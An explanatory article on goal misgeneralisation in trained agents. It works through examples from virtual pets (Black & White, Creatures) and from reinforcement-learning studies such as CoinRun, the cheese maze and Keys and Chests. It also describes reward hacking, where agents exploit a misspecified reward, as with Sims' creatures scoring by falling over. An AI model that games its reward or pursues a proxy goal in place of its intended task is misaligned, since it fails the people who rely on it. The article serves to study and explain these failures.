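# Unintended generalisation in trained embodied agents: what agents learn when they are taught a rule

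## What does it mean for a trained agent to extend a rule too far?

Unintended generalisation occurs when an agent acts competently in new situations but follows a different rule from the one its trainers meant to teach. The agent still moves well, avoids obstacles and finishes what it starts, but it does so with objects, in places or through actions that its trainers never had in mind. Because the agent performs well in training, the trainers usually discover the difference only when circumstances change.

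### Teaching an embodied agent

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a world from a position in it and acts there through a body. The body may be a robot's arm or wheels, or exist only in software; *Physical AI* (2026) counts both kinds of agent as embodied. A simulated world is a program that works out the result of each action, such as whether a push moves a box, and returns what the agent would perceive next. Simulations often run much faster than real time, which is one reason to use them according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed virtual creatures. Graphics processors can also run many copies of a world at once, and *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes large-scale robot training of this kind.

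Training produces a policy, a mapping from the agent's observations and instructions to its actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for simple mazes. Each policy takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and outputs one of four moves.

One of the two main ways to teach a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the trainers write a reward, a number that the agent receives as it tries different actions. As Barto describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives some representation of the world's current state at each time step and acts on it, and one step later it receives a reward and faces a new state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward, at once or later, become more frequent.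 Brown and Young's agents received +1 for reaching a particular object and −0.1 for every other step, so short routes gave the most total reward. These numbers don't identify the object, or even show that the reward depends on reaching one.

In imitation learning, the trainers supply demonstrations, which are recordings of what a person or another program perceived and did. The algorithm adjusts the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Robot developers can use both methods on the same policy. For example, *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) describes policies that imitate existing trajectories and then improve through trial, error and reward. With either method, the trainers provide a finite set of cases but not the rule they have in mind.

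### The red ball

Suppose trainers want a simulated household robot to fetch a red ball. In each episode, the robot starts in a room with a new arrangement of furniture and a few grey boxes, and it receives a reward when it brings the ball to the middle of the floor. The trainers overlook that the ball is the only red object and the only round object in every room, and that it always lies by the door. After enough practice, the robot fetches the ball every time.

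Five rules fit this record perfectly: "fetch the red ball", "fetch the red thing", "fetch the round thing", "fetch anything red or round" and "fetch whatever lies by the door". The taught rule is the behaviour the trainers meant to instil. The learned rule is the regularity that describes what the agent does, including in rooms it never met in training. Watching the robot in more rooms of the old kind will not show whether the two agree, because all five candidates lead to the same action there. Three altered rooms are enough to tell these five apart.

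| Learned rule | Red ball in the far corner, grey cube by the door | Red cube in the far corner, nothing by the door | Blue ball in the far corner, nothing by the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the red ball | Fetches the ball | Leaves the cube | Leaves the ball |
| Fetch the red thing | Fetches the ball | Fetches the cube | Leaves the ball |
| Fetch the round thing | Fetches the ball | Leaves the cube | Fetches the ball |
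| Fetch anything red or round | Fetches the ball | Fetches the cube | Fetches the ball |
| Fetch whatever lies by the door | Fetches the cube | Leaves the cube | Leaves the ball |

The altered rooms are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training rooms. A room with the sofa against another wall is new but not out-of-distribution. If the robot follows redness alone, then redness is a proxy, a feature that coincided with the intended target in training and that the agent follows instead.

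Moving the ball to the far corner reveals only whether the robot has learned the door rule. A robot that fetches any red object would still pass, and its trainers might stop testing there. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns more generally that a model may do well in unfamiliar conditions by accident, because of hidden assumptions, and still fail unexpectedly later.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross, or two different ones in successive stages. They then put 276 pairs of objects into new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were orderly, even though the training reward had not determined them. The researchers gave every object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent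 would reach more often. An agent can thus follow a stable learned rule in situations for which nobody taught it one, though a ranking of objects is looser than a rule like "fetch the red thing".

### Why trainers want generalisation

A robot that acted only when its camera image exactly matched one from training would almost never act. A robot trained to fetch a ball must also fetch it in dimmer light, from behind a chair, or when the ball is partly deflated. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that in many applications it is not feasible to gather training data that match the conditions in which the system will be used. The policy must therefore respond in the same way to images that differ, which means ignoring some differences and tracking others.

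A policy that depends almost entirely on redness can still fetch a squashed red ball, because it ignores shape. It fetches a tomato for the same reason. The policy maps both new images to actions in the same way. The ball counts as a success and the tomato as a mistake because of what the trainers intended, which is not in the data. If they had wanted the tomato too, the wider rule would have been a useful discovery. The learning algorithm has no separate part that produces only the bad extensions and that an engineer could switch off.

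### Many rules fit the same examples

This difficulty is older than machine learning, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave it a well-known form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald that anyone examines after *t*. A matching rule for the robot would be "fetch the red ball in the training rooms and a blue one everywhere else", which sounds absurd but is consistent with every training episode.

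Goodman raised a related problem, "constant companionship", against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to recover qualities such as colours from similarities between experiences alone. If green never occurs without black, Carnap's method cannot pick out green as a separate quality. Red, round and by-the-door likewise always occur together in the training rooms.

Suppose the robot's policy scores each object by adding a weight *r* if it is red, *s* if it is round and *d* if it lies by the door, then heads for the object with the highest score. In training, the ball has all three features and scores *r* + *s* + *d*, while everything else scores zero. Reward can increase this sum but cannot determine how it is divided among the three weights. Weights (*r*, *s*, *d*) of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) all send the robot to the ball in every training room. But if a red cube and a blue ball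 are placed in the far corner, the cube scores *r* and the ball scores *s*. The first set of weights then sends the robot to the cube, the second sends it to the ball, and the other two give a tie.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also compare underspecified training to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A training procedure is underspecified, in their terms, when it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh examples of the kind used in training. Their evidence comes from models for images, language and medical records, not from embodied agents. They repeated the training while changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models performed alike on ordinary tests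 but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular expected behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe agents in the same terms. Two settings of the same network can both do well in training and behave differently afterwards, and chance and the learner's inductive biases determine which one training produces.

An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to favour one generalisation over another. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, covers any basis for that choice other than consistency with the examples. A learner needs some such basis because the examples leave the choice open. After identical experience, a learner that picks up colour more readily than shape will tend to learn "fetch the red thing", while one with the opposite tendency will tend to learn "fetch the round thing". Langosco and colleagues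 expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way. Training in more varied rooms would eliminate some of the candidate rules but could never eliminate all of them.

### Goal misgeneralisation and capability failure

An agent has a capability failure when it does nothing competent in a new situation, which is different from competently following the wrong rule. If the furniture and the robot's starting point had never changed in training, the robot might have memorised a series of turns. Started from another corner, it would drive into a cupboard and stay there.

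Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its capabilities out-of-distribution while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, their agent for the video game CoinRun ran past a coin to the place where coins had been during training. They name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Both conditions are common, and in their view, whether the agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on inductive bias.

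Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. The intended behaviour was to follow the bot until the first penalty and then explore. The agent ended well below zero, whereas one that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

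Langosco and colleagues also turn the distinction into a calculation. Take an agent's path, τ, through a test world and ask how probable it would be under two accounts. One treats the path as the work of a policy that pursues some goal, and averages over the possible goals *R*:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight given to each goal in advance. The other account treats the path as the output of an arbitrary mapping, called a device, and averages over devices in the same way. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal account. In a small grid world, a policy that travelled to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and moved randomly when off it.

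The method's inventors acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in large worlds and that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition never fixes how low "low reward" must be. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little extra tuning. Without that condition, an agent that has only lost the ability to do the task might count as having the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and they state that their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal or to want to pursue it.

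Trainers have a practical reason to tell the two failures apart. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures which normally improve generalisation may fail to reduce goal misgeneralisation or may make it worse, because an agent that plans better also pursues the wrong target more effectively. For example, better navigation helps the robot that is stuck against the cupboard but brings the other robot to the tomato sooner.

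### Literal code and wrong rewards

A hand-written program can also go further than its author meant. If a programmer tells a robot to fetch any object whose colour falls within a certain range of reds, it will also fetch a red fire extinguisher. The robot is applying a rule the programmer wrote, not one it learned in training, so anyone who reads the code can find the rule and correct it.

Rewards can be wrong in a similar way. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated landscape, selecting them for their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or slither. Instead, as Lehman and colleagues recount, they evolved to be tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of error goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal is an imperfect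 stand-in for the intended one. It uses the term reward hacking for finding unintended shortcuts that score well.

Trainers can usually tell which problem they have by checking whether the unintended behaviour is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues note that it scores highly under a mis-specified reward but poorly in goal misgeneralisation. If the robot is rewarded whenever something red touches its gripper, a tomato gets the full reward, and the trainers need to rewrite the reward. If the robot is rewarded only for the ball, the tomato gets nothing, and the trainers need to change the training rooms or the learner's biases. One system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, because an agent may also generalise badly from a mis-specified reward.

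Some cases are harder to classify. Lehman and colleagues include an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune among their examples of badly chosen measures. In it, evolving neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost everything they sensed, because food and poison always alternated and a network could score perfectly by eating every second item. The score correctly rewarded eating food and punished eating poison, so by the test of Langosco and colleagues, the case belongs with unintended generalisation. The fix is consistent with that reading, since the researchers randomised the order of the items and left the scoring unchanged.

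## How can a few rewards teach a rule that nobody stated?

Rewarding an agent for one action in one situation also changes what it does in other situations, and the agent's learning method determines which ones. This is hard to observe in a large neural network because the learned rule depends on many weights at once. Virtual pets built between 1996 and 2008 were much simpler. In the 2001 computer game *Black & White*, a learned rule can be short enough to write down in full, so anyone can check by hand what nine rewards taught and what they left undetermined.

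### The creature in *Black & White*

In Lionhead Studios' *Black & White*, the player is a god who tries to win the obedience of several tribes of villagers. The player also raises a creature, a huge animal that roams the world on its own. After the creature acts, the player can stroke or slap it. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002) describes how the creature works, drawing on a design review by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer.

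The creature has a fixed set of desires, such as hunger and anger. Perceptrons, very simple neural networks that add up weighted inputs, set the strength of each desire. A lookup table connects each desire to a type of action, so a hungry creature looks for something to eat. The creature uses a decision tree to choose what to eat or attack. The tree is a set of questions about an object's features, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

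The creature starts with a link between hunger and eating, but it has to learn which things are worth eating. In Wexler's example, it takes a bite out of a fence, which tastes horrible and does little for its hunger. The creature then changes its food tree to avoid eating fences.

The creature also learns from commands. If the player repeatedly orders it to attack one type of villager, it learns a general rule that attacking that type is good and may later do so unprompted, even if the player wanted only the attacks they ordered.

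### Nine attacks on towns

Evans illustrated the learning method with a made-up creature that has attacked nine towns. Each town is friendly or enemy, has weak, medium or strong defences, and belongs to one of four tribes. The player's response to each attack becomes a number, negative for disapproval and positive for approval.

| Town | Defence | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
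| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |

The player never states a rule, but a person reading the table might guess that the player means "never attack friends, and attack enemies only when they are weak enough".

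Evans based the creature's learning method on ID3, which builds decision trees from examples and is described in Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). The program groups the examples by their values for each feature in turn and splits on the feature whose groups contain the most similar feedback. It then repeats the process within each group. The finished tree predicts how the player will respond, and the trade publication Game Developer also describes the creature's learning as predicting the player's response.

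One simple measure of similarity is squared spread, the sum of the squared differences between each feedback and the group's average. For all nine feedbacks, the average is −0.44 and the spread is 2.62. Separating friendly from enemy towns leaves no spread among the friendly ones, since each earned −1.0. The five enemy towns have an average of zero and a spread of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.40. Asking whether a town is friendly or enemy therefore removes 2.22 of the original 2.62. Asking about defence first would remove only 0.14, and asking about tribe 0.10.

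Among the enemy towns, defence removes 0.36 of the remaining 0.40 and tribe removes 0.22, so defence is the second question. The two enemy towns with medium defences still differ, at +0.2 and 0.0, and only their tribe separates them. Evans's published tree asks the same questions in the same order. If the creature attacks whenever it predicts feedback above zero, its learned rule is as follows:

- Leave every friendly town alone.
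- Attack an enemy town with weak defences, and leave one with strong defences alone.
- If an enemy town has medium defences, attack it if it is Greek and leave it alone if it is Aztec.

### The towns nobody judged

Two kinds of town, three levels of defence and four tribes make 24 combinations. The player has judged nine of them, which leaves 15.

| Unseen towns | Number | What the tree gives |
|---|---|---|
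| Friendly, all remaining combinations | 8 | Leave alone |
| Enemy, weak; Norse, Greek or Aztec | 3 | Attack |
| Enemy, strong; Celtic or Aztec | 2 | Leave alone |
| Enemy, medium; Celtic or Norse | 2 | No branch |

The eight answers about friendly towns are based on four harsh responses, but the three new attacks are based on a single stroke, +0.4 for attacking a weak enemy town that happened to be Celtic. If the player approved because of a grudge against the Celts, the creature has extended that approval to attacks on three tribes the player had no grudge against.

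The tree also treats medium-defended Greek and Aztec towns differently because two mild responses differed by 0.2. A player could have produced that difference just by being distracted after the Aztec attack.

The tree cannot classify the last two towns, because its question about tribe has branches only for Greek and Aztec. Pentaho's *Id3*, the documentation for a later implementation of Quinlan's method, warns that gaps of this kind can leave cases unclassified. The programmer must therefore add a fallback to decide whether the creature attacks. If the fallback is the average for the two medium-defended enemy towns the player did judge, which is +0.1, the creature attacks. If it is the average for all five enemy towns, which is 0.0, the creature holds back. The player's feedback is the same in both cases, so the programmer's choice of fallback determines what the creature does.

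### A different learner, a different rule

Now suppose the learner records only whether each feedback was positive, not its size. This is a natural way to apply ID3, which in its basic form sorts examples into classes. Two of the nine attacks, those on the weak Celtic and medium Greek enemy towns, earned positive feedback.

The usual measure of disorder in such a group is entropy. If a share *p* of the feedbacks is positive, the entropy in bits is

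H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the feedback is of one kind and 1 when it is divided equally between two kinds. For all nine attacks it is H(2/9) = 0.764. After a split, the program averages the entropies of the groups, weighted by their size, and the reduction in entropy is called the information gain. Separating friendly from enemy towns gives four friendly towns with an entropy of 0 and five enemy towns with an entropy of H(2/5) = 0.971. The weighted average is 0.539, so the gain is 0.225. When the program does the same calculation for the other features, the best feature is different from before.

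| First question | Squared spread removed, out of 2.62 | Information gain, out of 0.764 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or enemy? | 2.22 | 0.225 |
| Which defence? | 0.14 | 0.152 |
| Which tribe? | 0.10 | 0.236 |

Tribe comes out narrowly ahead because neither the Norse nor the Aztec towns brought any positive feedback, so two of its four groups are uniform. Splitting nine examples into four groups also helps, because small groups are more likely to be uniform by chance.

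The second learner never attacks Norse or Aztec towns. It attacks Celtic towns if they are enemies, and Greek towns if they are enemies with medium defences. (In the Greek group, the remaining two features tie, and this version splits on friendly or enemy first.) Like the first learner, it leaves all friendly towns alone and fits all nine attacks. But the two trees agree about only one of the seven enemy towns that the player has not judged.

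| Unseen enemy town | Learner that uses the size of feedback | Learner that uses only positive or not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, Norse | Attack | Leave alone |
| Weak, Greek | Attack | No branch |
| Weak, Aztec | Attack | Leave alone |
| Medium, Celtic | No branch | Attack |
| Medium, Norse | No branch | Leave alone |
| Strong, Celtic | Leave alone | Attack |
| Strong, Aztec | Leave alone | Leave alone |

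The second creature would attack a strongly defended Celtic town, even though the player disapproved of both earlier attacks on strongly defended enemies. The player trained both creatures in the same way, but they differ in their inductive bias, which here is one line of arithmetic. Neural networks are also biased towards some features over others, although nobody writes that bias down as a formula.

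A small change in the feedback can matter as much as the choice of learner. Suppose the player had responded to the attack on the medium-defended Aztec town with +0.1 instead of 0.0, making three of the nine feedbacks positive. The second learner would then first ask whether a town was friendly or enemy, because that question would gain 0.379 bits, while asking about tribe would gain only 0.168. Defence would then separate the enemy towns perfectly, and the creature would attack all of them except the strongly defended ones. Its targets would include weakly defended Norse towns, which it would not otherwise have attacked.

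### Which surprises came from learning?

Some of the creature's odd behaviour had nothing to do with training. Peter Molyneux, who led the game's development, has described a creature that swiped at its own leg because its code made it look for the nearest nutritious thing. Its leg presumably counted as nutritious, and nothing could be nearer. Excluding the creature's own body from the search would correct this. By contrast, the code contains no rule about weak Norse towns. The attack on them results from the player's feedback and the splitting method together, and more feedback could reverse it.

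A story from before the game's release is harder to believe. Gamer.nl's *games worden slimmer* quotes a BBC News report about a creature that kept losing a stone-throwing game. It supposedly heated a rock, placed it among the stones and laughed when its rival burned its hands. This would require a plan with several steps, but Wexler calls the lack of such planning a drastic omission from the creature's design. Chance or an observer's generous interpretation seems a more likely explanation. The account gives no record of what the creature had learned beforehand.

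In PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world*, the writer describes training his creature, an ape. He slapped it for eating the character who gives the tutorials, patted it on the head for eating a pig, then slapped it again for eating a villager. He says such feedback refined the ape's behaviour, and that teaching it to distinguish between things it might eat felt like a conversation.

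This teaching is uncertain. The first slap did not stop the ape from eating a villager, which the writer considered the same offence as eating the tutor. The ape may have drawn too narrow a lesson from the slap, or one slap may have been too weak to change its choice. Both "eat animals but not people" and "eat only pigs" are consistent with all three responses. Offering the ape a sheep would have helped to tell these rules apart, but the article reports no such test. The writer came to trust the ape to tend crops and put out fires, though it still fouled the grain store.

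### Rewards and categories in *Creatures*

Five years before *Black & White*, the game *Creatures* used strokes and slaps to train the small neural networks of Norns, the furry animals that players look after. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) report that the first generation's brain had about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. A network of that size is harder to read than a decision tree, but the designers labelled the inputs and outputs, so it is possible to trace how a reward given in one situation affects behaviour in another.

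When an object is in a Norn's line of sight, a cell that represents the object's class becomes active, and the Norn does not process a picture. Zucconi, in an article that accompanies a documentary on the game's AI, lists 26 classes, including food, toys, animals and lifts. By defining these classes, the designers specified which objects should count as similar. Because all food activates the same cell, a lesson about one piece of food can carry over to every other piece.

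The Norn has 16 cells for actions, four of which Zucconi lists as unused. It performs the action whose cell is most active and directs it at the object that currently holds its attention. The same action can have very different effects on different objects. In Zucconi's list, pushing food means eating it, pushing another Norn means mating with it, and pushing a lift means going up.

A Norn has 640 "concept" cells between these inputs and its actions. Each cell receives between one and four of about 128 sensory inputs and fires only when all of its inputs are active, so one cell might represent "I am hungry and food is near". A Norn can hold only a tiny fraction of the roughly 11 million possible combinations. The cells start with random wiring. Those that are repeatedly relevant to reward or punishment tend to keep their connections, while others lose them and become free to represent something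 else.

Suppose a hungry Norn pushes a piece of food and becomes less hungry. The resulting reward strengthens the recently used connections between the active concept cells and "push". If one of those cells represents "hungry and food is near" and another represents "something is near", the reward can strengthen both cells' connections, because it doesn't indicate which description mattered. The next time the Norn stands near a toy, the second cell will add some support for pushing the toy.

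The designers intended this overlap. As Grand and colleagues explain, a new situation with features A, B, C and D can activate cells for D alone, or for A, B and D together, if the Norn already has those cells. It cannot activate a cell for B, C, D and E, because E is absent. In their example, a Norn meets a big green thing with staring eyes for the first time. Kissing things with staring eyes has gone badly before, and so has hitting big green things. The Norn is now less likely to do either, so it tries something else, even though nobody has taught it anything about this object.

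Further experience can narrow an overgeneralised lesson. If the green thing turns out to be harmless, the cell for its full combination of features learns this along with the cells for its parts. Since fuller combinations are meant to fire more strongly, the exception can gradually outweigh the general rule. Each connection also has two weights. The short-term weight changes sharply after a single slap, while the long-term weight follows slowly, as a moving average. Grand and colleagues chose this design because a situation may not always be as bad as the first experience suggests.

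A player who watches a Norn behave well can't be sure of having taught it, because some behaviour is inherited. Zucconi lists 19 instincts in first-generation Norns, 11 of which favour doing what the player says, such as pushing on hearing "push". Another favours eating when hungry. Grand and colleagues describe what looked like social behaviour, including cooperation over a ball and chases prompted by "unrequited love", but found it very difficult to tell how much was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to see human motives. They present their work as engineering and offer no experimental results.

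### A dog that learned from everything

In 2008 the company Novamente demonstrated a virtual dog for Second Life, an online world where people move about as simulated characters. *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a blog's copy of a New Scientist report from March 2008, describes two ways the dog learned.

The first was deliberate teaching, in which the owner announces a lesson, for example by typing "I am going to teach you to sit", and then demonstrates. The dog copies parts of what it sees without knowing which parts matter, so it may lie down instead. It tries variations and keeps those that seem to make "good dog" more likely. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) call the general method imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*. The program scores candidate behaviours against the demonstrations, then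 refines them using praise and correction. This gives the dog more information than a stroke alone would, but it must still work out whether "sit" refers to the folded legs, the lowered body or the place where its owner sat.

The dog's second way of learning needed no lesson. The dog had built-in desires such as hunger and thirst, explored partly at random and recorded everything that happened. It then searched the record for sequences of events and actions that tended to come before a desire was satisfied. According to the report, the dog could learn things this way that people had not meant to teach. For example, it might learn to touch its bowl when a human walked into the room, because doing so made food more likely. Ben Goertzel of Novamente called this a rudimentary form of communication by gesture.

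Unlike in the attacks on towns, the owner in the bowl example taught a rule without trying to, just by feeding the dog. With this method, the dog could also learn a habit that has no effect. If an owner always fed the dog on entering the room, and the dog happened to touch its bowl each time, the record would not show whether touching it mattered. The dog could find out only by sometimes keeping away from the bowl, which is one benefit of random exploration.

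Novamente planned to pool what the pets learned on its servers, so that once one dog had mastered a trick, the others would learn it more easily. An accidental lesson could spread the same way. The report describes a company's demonstration and gives no counts of lessons, successes or mistakes, so it is unknown how often any of this happened. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the ideas but asked in the same report what results showed progress over earlier attempts.

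## Which unintended generalisations have been recorded?

The makers of virtual pets published designs and anecdotes but no controlled tests of what their animals had learned. In 2021 and 2022, two groups of researchers ran such tests on neural networks. They trained agents with a reward that correctly described the task, then looked at what the agents did when circumstances changed.

Langosco and colleagues sorted their cases by what the agent followed instead of the intended target: a direction, a location, one of several visual features, or an object useful only as a means. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the agent imitated a partner instead.

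| What was carried over | World | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction | CoinRun | The coin lies at the far right | The coin may lie anywhere |
| A place | Maze with cheese | The cheese lies in the top right corner | The cheese may lie anywhere |
| A surface feature | Maze with a line | The target is yellow and a line | A yellow gem competes with a red line |
| A means | Keys and Chests | Two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest |
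| A means | Monster Gridworld | Episodes last 25 steps | Episodes last 200 steps |
| A means (loosely) | Tree Gridworld | Trees are plentiful | The agent's own felling makes them scarce |
| Someone to imitate | World of spheres | The partner knows the right order | The partner takes a wrong order |

Langosco and colleagues adapted their four worlds from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Each agent normally practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and did not see the altered version beforehand. The agents chose each action from the pixels of the current screen and had no memory, so an agent that found no reward in the usual spot could not remember that and try something else.

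### A direction

CoinRun is a two-dimensional game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin for a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random reachable spots, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same result. Their agent still dodged the hazards but received no reward before the episode timed out. Changing the image's contrast had a different effect, which Langosco and colleagues present as a capability failure.

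The moved coin rules out "go to the coin" as the learned rule, but the agent could still have learned either "keep moving right" or "go to the end wall", because the wall always stands at the far right. To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. So its movements were not aimed at the wall, although another part of the same network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates there.

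The agent may not ignore the coin completely. An agent that could not see coins would still run into some by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their trained agent missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, also reports a small advantage of 3.63% for the standard agent. Its plausible explanation is that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer covers more ground, so it meets more coins. "Keep moving right" is the simplest rule that fits, but the agent may also be weakly drawn to coins.

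### A place

In the second world, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese at random spots again, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Mazes make it easier than CoinRun levels to tell whether an agent has learned to go to a place or in a direction. The path to the top-right corner often leads left or down first, so an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck behind a wall. This agent reached the corner in new mazes, so it was not following that simple rule. But it could be following either the corner's position on the screen or its appearance, since the outer walls are oriented differently at each corner, and moving the cheese does not distinguish between these two rules.

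This can happen even when the cheese isn't in exactly the same place every time. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but the researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

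*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why a few exceptions may not be enough. In some training levels, every optimal way to pursue the proxy is also an optimal way to pursue the intended goal. Training on these levels can never teach the agent to give up the proxy. Let α be the share of the other training levels, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy optimally loses no reward in the first kind of level and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α.

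Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average score. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at one that pursues only the proxy. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, and training gets within 1% of the best score, it may produce an agent that always runs to the corner. The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in grid mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and found that a standard training method did produce agents that favoured the corner.

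### A surface feature

In Langosco and colleagues' third world, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. As with the household robot's tomato, this is a mistake only if the trainers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

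The test is weaker evidence against "find the line" than it appears. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This made line-shaped objects disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent with the rule "go to whichever object is visible" would therefore also have favoured the gem.

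Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, reduced the maze to five squares by five, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility cannot fully explain the preference. Several had no preference but navigated the maze just as well.

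On its way to a yellow line in this small maze, an agent accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that picks up one object first in 80% of trials is therefore showing as strong a preference as the maze allows.

When the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line, so "colour matters more than shape" is too broad a description of the learned rule. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this mainly to whether an agent had learned to detect its target through the red or the green component of the image. An agent that picks the yellow gem over the red line may therefore be following yellow as people see it or just one component of it, and the original test does not distinguish between these.

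### A means turned into an end

In Keys and Chests, the agent explores a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests. Every key opens a chest, so the agent does well to collect all five. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This delayed its reward for that chest, and its training counted a reward as worth 0.1% less for each step of delay. A detour of 100 steps reduces the value of a later reward by almost 10%.

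This behaviour rules out "fetch a key when a chest needs one". Langosco and colleagues describe the learned rule as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect all the keys, then open the chests" would fit many of the same episodes. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. Neither description fits this well, since reaching the displayed keys would not give the agent any more keys. "Go to anything that looks like a key" explains it better, although the agent did this only occasionally.

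Shah and colleagues created a similar situation with shields. In Monster Gridworld, the agent collects apples on a grid, worth 1 point each, while monsters chase it. Touching a monster loses the agent 1 point unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the contact destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields have no other value. The intended behaviour is to collect shields while there are monsters and then concentrate on apples.

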